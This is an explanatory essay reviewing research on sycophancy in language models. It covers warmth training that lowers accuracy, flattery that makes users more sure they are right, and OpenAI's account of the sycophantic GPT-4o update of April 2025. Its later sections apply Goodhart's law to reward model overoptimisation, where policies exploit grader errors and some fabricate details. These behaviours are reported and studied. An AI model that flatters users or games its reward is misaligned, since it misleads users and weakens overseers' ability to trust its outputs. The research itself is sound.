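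A response with practical content isn't necessarily kind, though. In 35 other scenarios the user wanted only comfort, and one model offered unrequested solutions 41.9% of the time. Some models that rarely failed the deletion test often did this.

### Training models to sound warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, Nature) reports the largest experiment on the effects of warmth training. It defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, so the training target was explicitly the user's impression of the model.

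The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply more warmly. They told it to preserve all factual details and to include reassurance, caring language and validation of the user's feelings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes these instructions. The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. No grader scored the models' own answers during this training, so any side effects came from imitation alone.

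The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and disinformation. The researchers also added statements to the questions, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a remark that the user felt sad. They scored 439,792 responses in total. The table shows how much more often, on average, the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
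|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the effect of sadness is clear, and it is the most troubling because developers most want a warm model for sad users. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives a more dangerous example on the project's web page. A warm model asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack might call it "an interesting response", while most models would call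 it a hoax.

Press coverage used larger numbers. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The paper's abstract gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, which must refer to particular models and conditions, since the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The 40% is a relative increase. For example, a model that went from endorsing 25% of false beliefs to 35% would be 40% more likely to endorse them, an increase of 10 percentage points.

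Further tests ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and they were always more accurate than the warm models. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, because its cold version was unstable in training and needed a lower learning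 rate, which could itself have done less damage.

The researchers suspect that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns one habit also learns the other. The rewriting may have contributed too, since a rewriter told to reassure people could easily have softened a correction without changing any stated fact. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

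### What flattery does to the people who receive it

It is easy to detect when a model agrees with a false belief about heart attacks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied cases with no reference answer to check against in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). A model can flatter people even while contradicting them. For example, when a user says they think they did something wrong, the model might reply that they did what was right for them.

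One study measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's past or proposed actions. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

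The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is best read as a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a relative increase over zero can't be calculated. The rates also exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 general questions.

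The comparison depends on which humans one asks. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the human answers to the general questions came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, the researchers accept that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend using judges with no stake in the quarrel, arguing that users often take AI to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online raters.

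Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how flattery affects people's views of their own conflicts. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts where public opinion was against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, up to 2.04 and 1.45 points. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received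 flattering ones.

One of the experiments also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone didn't significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Toning down the warm language but leaving the endorsement in place would therefore probably not have helped. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but didn't weaken the effect of the endorsement.

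The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the critical replies may account for as much of the gap as the flattering ones. The researchers also measured the effects immediately after one exchange, so the results don't show whether anyone later repaired a real relationship. And in a real quarrel the participant may have been right, in which case feeling less inclined to apologise does no harm. Still, a reply that makes people more sure of themselves, whether or not they are right, is poor evidence of concern for them.

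### How approval feeds back into training

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. They often described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest. If people can't recognise flattery, asking them to rate honesty as well as quality won't remove it from the data.

Suppose people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so if a group consists of one flattering reply and one frank reply that differ in nothing else, the flattering one gets an advantage of +1 and the frank one −1. The advantages would be the same if people chose the flattering reply 99% of the time. Across many prompts, training can therefore make the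 policy flatter users habitually, even when people only slightly prefer flattery.

Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, made a similar point in a letter to Science, calling sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of such signals, as quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Developers also have a commercial reason to leave sycophancy uncorrected, since flattered users return. Removing users' ratings from the data might not be enough to prevent it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model trained on preference pairs that look harmless can still pick up sycophancy from a teacher model.

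### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case of this in its own product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

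In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

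OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. This trial relied on the same kind of approval that the training had just started to reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to pass. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called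 this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Correcting for flattery can make a model cold

An obvious remedy is to push the model towards accuracy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when developers do this. A simulated user talks to a model for ten turns, pressing it to agree or sharing something painful, and an AI judge scores sycophancy and validation separately. Validation means acknowledging what the user feels without exaggerating it or agreeing with their mistakes. If someone's friends have humiliated them for believing the Earth is flat, a good reply acknowledges the humiliation and still says the Earth is round.

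To test for validation, the judge ignores the warm words and checks whether the reply still addresses the person who shared the problem. "I'm so sorry" therefore gets little credit if the rest of the reply could have been written to anyone.

With ordinary instructions, the eight models gave in to or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, and seven of them rarely failed on validation. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but validation failures also rose in all eight, significantly in five. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4% while validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1% while validation failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in validation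 failures.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four models. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9%, and validation failures in all four models stayed at or below their original rates. The accuracy-first instructions still reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more, so some conflict between the two scores remained. The researchers had tuned the combined instructions against their own scoring rules, so those instructions may work less well elsewhere.

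### Whether warmth must cost accuracy

Hursthouse's point about painful truths also applies to someone who believes that coughing stops heart attacks, since agreeing with them isn't kind. In such cases, truth conflicts with the signs of concern. Developers need to know whether they can train a model to produce those signs without making it less accurate.

The strongest evidence that training for warmth reduces accuracy is that all five models in the Nature study became less accurate when trained to be warm, while the cold versions mostly didn't. Warm instructions without training had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The problem may also extend beyond one training method. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating flattery, found a link between seeming empathic and seeming sycophantic, and warned that increasing empathy alone won't solve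 the problem.

Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the performance loss in the Nature study came from training on casual conversations and then testing on exam-style questions, rather than from warmth. They rebuilt the study's training data at about ten times the size and added a version with the original replies unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies lowered performance about as much as training on warm ones, and sometimes more. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version.

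Differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict the cold controls. Shi and colleagues used far more training data and only small models, which further training damages more easily. They also tested medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, while the Nature study let models answer freely. A warm model has less room to soften a correction when it only picks an option. Their result is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all of the loss in small models, but it doesn't explain why the larger models in the Nature study did worse with warm replies than with cold ones.

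In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. Factual recall and medical knowledge now changed little in either version. Honesty under pressure, which they measured with 125 examples from the MASK test, did not hold up as well (scores are percentages, and higher is more honest):

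| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Every model became less honest when the training was warm throughout, and was more honest with matched tones than with constant warmth. This supports a narrower version of the Nature study's conclusion, in which the harm comes from being warm regardless of the situation. However, the constantly warm versions usually scored higher for empathy than the tone-matched ones. In a single run on one model, reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy also raised empathy but lowered honesty and factual recall.

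Other findings suggest that this drawback is avoidable. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that sycophantic agreement, flattering praise and genuine agreement correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. They were able to strengthen or weaken each behaviour without affecting the others. Ariel and Laban compared successive versions of one open model, OLMo-2, on scenarios that combined distress with a hard practical constraint. Comfort replaced help in 52.3% of replies after the model learned from example answers, and in 13.8% after further training on preferences. Preference training can therefore reduce empty comfort as well as encourage flattery, depending on which replies the preferences favour.

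The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the method, and it is largest when training rewards or imitates warmth everywhere. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. The second idea is attractive because it breaks the association between warmth and agreement in the training data, by including many cases in which someone who is plainly on the user's side tells them they are wrong.

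## How selecting for a high score weakens its link to the value

A proxy can track a value well across ordinary answers and still be misleading when used to select the highest-scoring one. For example, warm replies may be kinder than average, but the warmest reply in a thousand may be mostly flattery. How misleading the highest scores are depends on how large the scoring errors can get and which answers they favour.

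### A score as value plus error

Suppose that the proxy score $M$ of an answer is its intended value $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi):

$$M = G + \xi$$

Suppose also that $\xi$ is independent of $G$, so that knowing how good an answer is tells you nothing about the error in its score. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of $\xi$ divided by the variance of $G$. A small $\varepsilon$ means that errors are small compared with the real differences between answers. An independent error adds nothing to the covariance of $M$ and $G$, so the correlation between score and value is

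$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(M,G)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(M)\,\text{Var}(G)}} = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\sqrt{(\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi))\,\text{Var}(G)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

If errors vary half as much as values ($\varepsilon = 0.5$), the correlation is 0.89. If they vary equally, it is 0.71.

Picking the highest $M$ also picks large positive errors, even though the errors have nothing to do with the values. If one die gives an answer's value and another gives the error in its score, the error die averages 3.5 over all rolls. Among rolls that total 11 or 12, it averages 5.7, because a total that high requires at least a 5 on each die. Likewise, the top-ranked reply to the person with the headache is probably good, but it probably also had a lenient grader.

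### Normal errors

Suppose that values and errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with averages of zero, and that $G$ has a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of an answer with score $M$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \frac{M}{1+\varepsilon^2} = \rho^2 M$$

and the rest of the score, $(1-\rho^2)M$, is error. If $\rho$ is 0.9, value makes up 81% of a high score on average. The table applies this to best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

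| Answers generated | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

As selection gets stronger, the winner's score overstates its value by a larger amount, but the value keeps rising too. If all errors behaved this way, Goodhart's law would be a reason to expect the winner's value to fall somewhat short of its score, but not a reason to stop selecting.

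In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure the correlation between score and value within the top fraction $\alpha$ of answers by score. With normally distributed errors, this correlation falls towards zero as $\alpha$ shrinks, but extremely slowly. It stays high roughly as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\exp(-1/2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the value. This threshold is the top 12% of answers if the correlation across all answers is 0.9, and about one answer in 50 billion if it is 0.99.

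Selection still helps beyond that bound. The top scores are so close together that the differences between them are mostly error, but the top-scoring group as a whole is still far better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this benign Goodhart in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Selection may therefore have worked even if scores no longer predict quality among the top-scoring answers.

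### Heavier tails

How much a very high score reveals about an answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rare. Suppose that half of all answers are bad ($G = 0$) and half are good ($G = 1$). A bad answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good one needs an error of 9. If errors of 10 are much rarer than errors of 9, a score of 10 is strong evidence that the answer is good. If they are about equally rare, the score is almost no evidence. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three error distributions that each have a scale of 1.

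| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

If a score's errors follow a Laplace distribution, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so higher scores soon stop adding information about how good an answer is. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is nearly as common as one of 99, so an answer that scores 100 is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random.

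Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that this pattern is general when values are bounded and errors are independent of them. As N grows, best-of-N selection keeps improving with normal errors and reaches a plateau with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average value of an answer drawn without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak Goodhart when further selection becomes useless and strong Goodhart when it becomes harmful. They produce the weak form by adding exponentially distributed errors to values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the score required for selection is high enough, the correlation between score and value among the selected answers is exactly zero, and raising the threshold further doesn't change their average value. Errors that follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, produce the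 strong form. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected answers increases and then drops sharply, though only to what it would have been without selection.

If values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on whether values or errors have the heavier tail. When superb answers are more common than enormous errors, most of the top scores belong to superb answers, and the score becomes a better guide to value as selection gets stricter. When enormous errors are more common, they account for most of the top scores, and stricter selection eventually makes the chosen answers worse.

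For heavier-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of answers than $\varepsilon$ can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about the top half, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far stricter than those for normal errors, and the correlation alone is not enough to determine which limits apply.

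The rule is better treated as a warning than as a threshold. It rests on formulas for very small $\varepsilon$, but even a correlation of 0.9 implies an $\varepsilon$ of 0.48. It can also be much too strict. In one of the paper's examples, where values and errors both follow power laws and $\varepsilon$ is 1/256, the harm begins only when selecting about the top one in four million.

### Errors that depend on the value

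Independence is the least realistic assumption in the model. For example, a grader who can't spot false claims about brain tumours will overrate the replies that contain them.

If values and errors are normal but correlated, the consequences are mild. Let $a$ be the variance of $G$, $b$ the variance of $\xi$ and $c$ their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, above a high threshold $m$, the expected value of the selected answers is roughly

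$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the fraction is 0.8 when the errors are independent of the value ($c = 0$). It falls to 0.71 if the score tends to overrate good answers ($c = 0.25$). It rises to 1 if the score tends to underrate good answers and overrate bad ones ($c = -0.25$), as a cautious grader who keeps marks close to the average would. High scores then no longer overstate the value on average. In all three cases, the average value rises at a constant rate as the score rises.

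The result can be worse when the spread of the errors differs between good and bad answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored without error. Errors average zero at every level of value, and none has a heavy tail. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because an error of 8 is far more common than a value of 8. Strict selection therefore does no better than picking at random, and Gui and colleagues show that it can do worse if errors vary most among the worst answers.

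Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-N selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score are normal, that right answers have the higher average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$), and that wrong answers vary more ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). The wrong answers catch up at roughly

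$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose right answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2, their top score catches up with that of the right answers at about 7 answers. If it is 1.5, this happens at about 3,000. A modest difference in spread therefore determines whether a developer can safely generate thousands of answers or only a handful. Wrong answers plausibly often vary more in score than right ones, since some are obviously wrong and others are fluent enough to fool the grader.

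In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, errors in the score have the same average and variance at every level of value, but their tails get heavier as the value falls. Stricter selection then lowers the expected value without limit. In another case, constructed by Majka and El-Mhamdi, very large errors occur almost only when the value is near its minimum, so selection drives the value down to that minimum. They reserve the term "strong Goodhart" for this outcome.

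They add that the decline is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, but they compare cases at the same score threshold, which excludes far more answers when the tail is light. When selection is very strict, their formulas imply that keeping the same fraction of answers leads to about the same decline, however heavy the tail.

These examples are all invented, so they show only what is possible. But there is a general reason to expect graders to overrate bad answers the most. A grader can hardly overrate an excellent reply, because it already deserves a score near the top of the scale, while a false but comforting reply can score far above what it deserves.

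### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers penalize KL divergence, a measure of distance from the reference model, during training. They hope this will keep the policy giving the kinds of answers that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

A policy can get around the penalty by behaving as before almost all the time and very occasionally producing an answer that scores far higher than it deserves. Suppose the reference model's answers score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail. If a new policy scores 10,000 once in 1,000 answers, its average reward rises by about 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If it scores a million once in 100,000 answers, the reward again rises by about 10 and the divergence is about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability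 of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10, so a penalty would have a real effect.

Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when a policy earns arbitrarily high reward but has no more value than the reference model. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty for diverging from the reference model lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high value.

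Best-of-N selection is less vulnerable to this trick, because it can make any given answer at most N times more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this method avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of reward distributions. But heavy-tailed errors can still cancel all of its gains.

### The curves of 2022

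Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model's preferences and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimised against the proxies, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

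The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising, an effect they called overoptimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods (they are not the selected fraction or the penalty weight). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Doubling the distance takes many more answers, because the KL divergence of best-of-n selection, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$. A curve that peaked at the best of 32 answers would lose all its gains at about the best of 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses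 its gains at about 2.7 times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse, and the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

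Gao, Schulman and Hilton pointed out that independent normal errors can't produce a peak. They attributed the decline mainly to the policy moving away from the kinds of answers the proxy had learned to score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the value. Both explanations could be right, since a proxy may make its largest errors on answers that are unfamiliar and bad.

The pattern also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In both studies, though, another model's output stands in for the true value, so the curves leave out any gap between that output and what people want.

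### Measurements in current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score reachable by selection grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship held exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the peak gain by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but returns diminish steeply under both formulas.

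Their theory explains why data and optimisation have to increase together. The possible gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence the developer allows and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to use.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies from the same two families, with two larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, then fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and the decline was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

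In one of their runs, the unmatched share of the gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. This share would stay constant if the errors were independent and normal, so that assumption seems too optimistic for reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn what the proxy gets wrong. What it learns depends on the proxy. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their trained policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so much less often, but left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

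The value itself can also decline as the proxy score rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was below 0.01, so a small divergence did not guarantee a small loss of accuracy. On a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

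### Which tails occur in practice

There is little direct evidence on the tails of reward model scores, but it mostly suggests that they are light. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that one model's scores for answers from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. The best they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, while raising average reward by less than 0.03. However, light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and a test of two fairly small models from 2024 is weak evidence about today's largest ones.

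Rubric scores can't literally have heavy tails, because they can't go above 1. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but errors that depend on the value can still do damage, because a rubric can give full marks to bad answers.

Gui and colleagues looked for declines directly in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate experiment, four reward models ranked 256 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems. None showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When the models were given only the answers, one model's accuracy was highest when it chose from 4 answers and about 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256.

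These results don't extend to stricter selection than the researchers tested. The highest-scoring of N answers usually falls in about the top 1/N of scores, so a trial with 32 answers provides very little evidence about a fault confined to the top thousandth. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to such a fault. Gui and colleagues simulated a case in which the score's ranking accuracy was 0.83 and strict selection still did harm.

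*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-reward answers, and that a proxy gives close to the best possible results if it correctly ranks a large enough top group, such as the best 40%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on the gain in true reward during training, and argues that not all of them are harmful. Measures of reward model quality that accounted for this usually predicted the trained model's performance better than standard measures did.

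Maier and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the mathematics. They argue that because nobody can write down the intended value exactly, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or find the breaking point in advance. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. The plateaus in recent experiments are some evidence against this view, but those experiments used small models and limited the optimisation.

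The argument about the breaking point is weaker for truthfulness than for kindness. If someone can check the answers, a developer can compare the highest scores with the truth. Gui and colleagues did this with half of their data to choose a limit on N, and their measure of errors at the top of the ranking reliably predicted where the limit would help on the other half. For kindness, a developer would usually have only another proxy to compare the scores with.

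## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A score with no grading errors can still leave out something that matters, as a fact-checking score leaves out kindness. Training on that score does nothing to preserve kindness, and may reduce it if less kind answers score higher. Researchers have proved several theorems about how much damage this can do. Most of them concern unlimited optimisation or the worst possible proxy, so applying them to real training requires some care.

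### Why maximising a proxy minimises what it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up limited resources. Each feature has a lowest possible level. The designer gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

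They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest level. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can go, but some omitted feature is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources.
3. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes raises the proxy.
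4. So the proxy was not as high as it could go after all.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The best possible site has 5 units of each feature, which gives a value of 20. Maximising the proxy instead gives about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which lowers the value to 14.1. A site that began with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being could rise in value from 16 to 20 as the proxy increased, and then fall to 14.1.

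The proof depends on two assumptions that can fail for a chatbot. The first is that the omitted feature competes with the proxy for resources. A sentence of sympathy contains no false claims, so deleting it would not raise a score for the share of claims that are true. If replies had a strict word limit and the score counted true facts, the sentence would take up space and training would tend to remove it. The second is that the proxy can always be raised by adding more of something it includes. A rubric score stops at 1, so once a reply meets every item, cutting anything else cannot raise the score.

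Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the proof does not require the features in the proxy to be valuable, so it also covers a proxy that merely tends to accompany the value. Suppose a developer wants replies that address the user's problem, and scores them on sympathetic phrases because such replies usually contain them. If the phrases and practical help compete for space, maximising the phrases removes the help, and the correlation that justified the score disappears.

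### Two features worked through

Losing an omitted feature can still leave the world better off overall. Neth shows this with two features, happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). Value is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources impose the limit

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone.

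The best state has about 3.32 units of each feature, for a total value of about 6.64. Maximising happiness drives beauty to 0, which leaves $2^x = 19$, so happiness and total value are both about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

The table shows the most happiness available at each level of beauty.

| Beauty | Most happiness possible | Total value |
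|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

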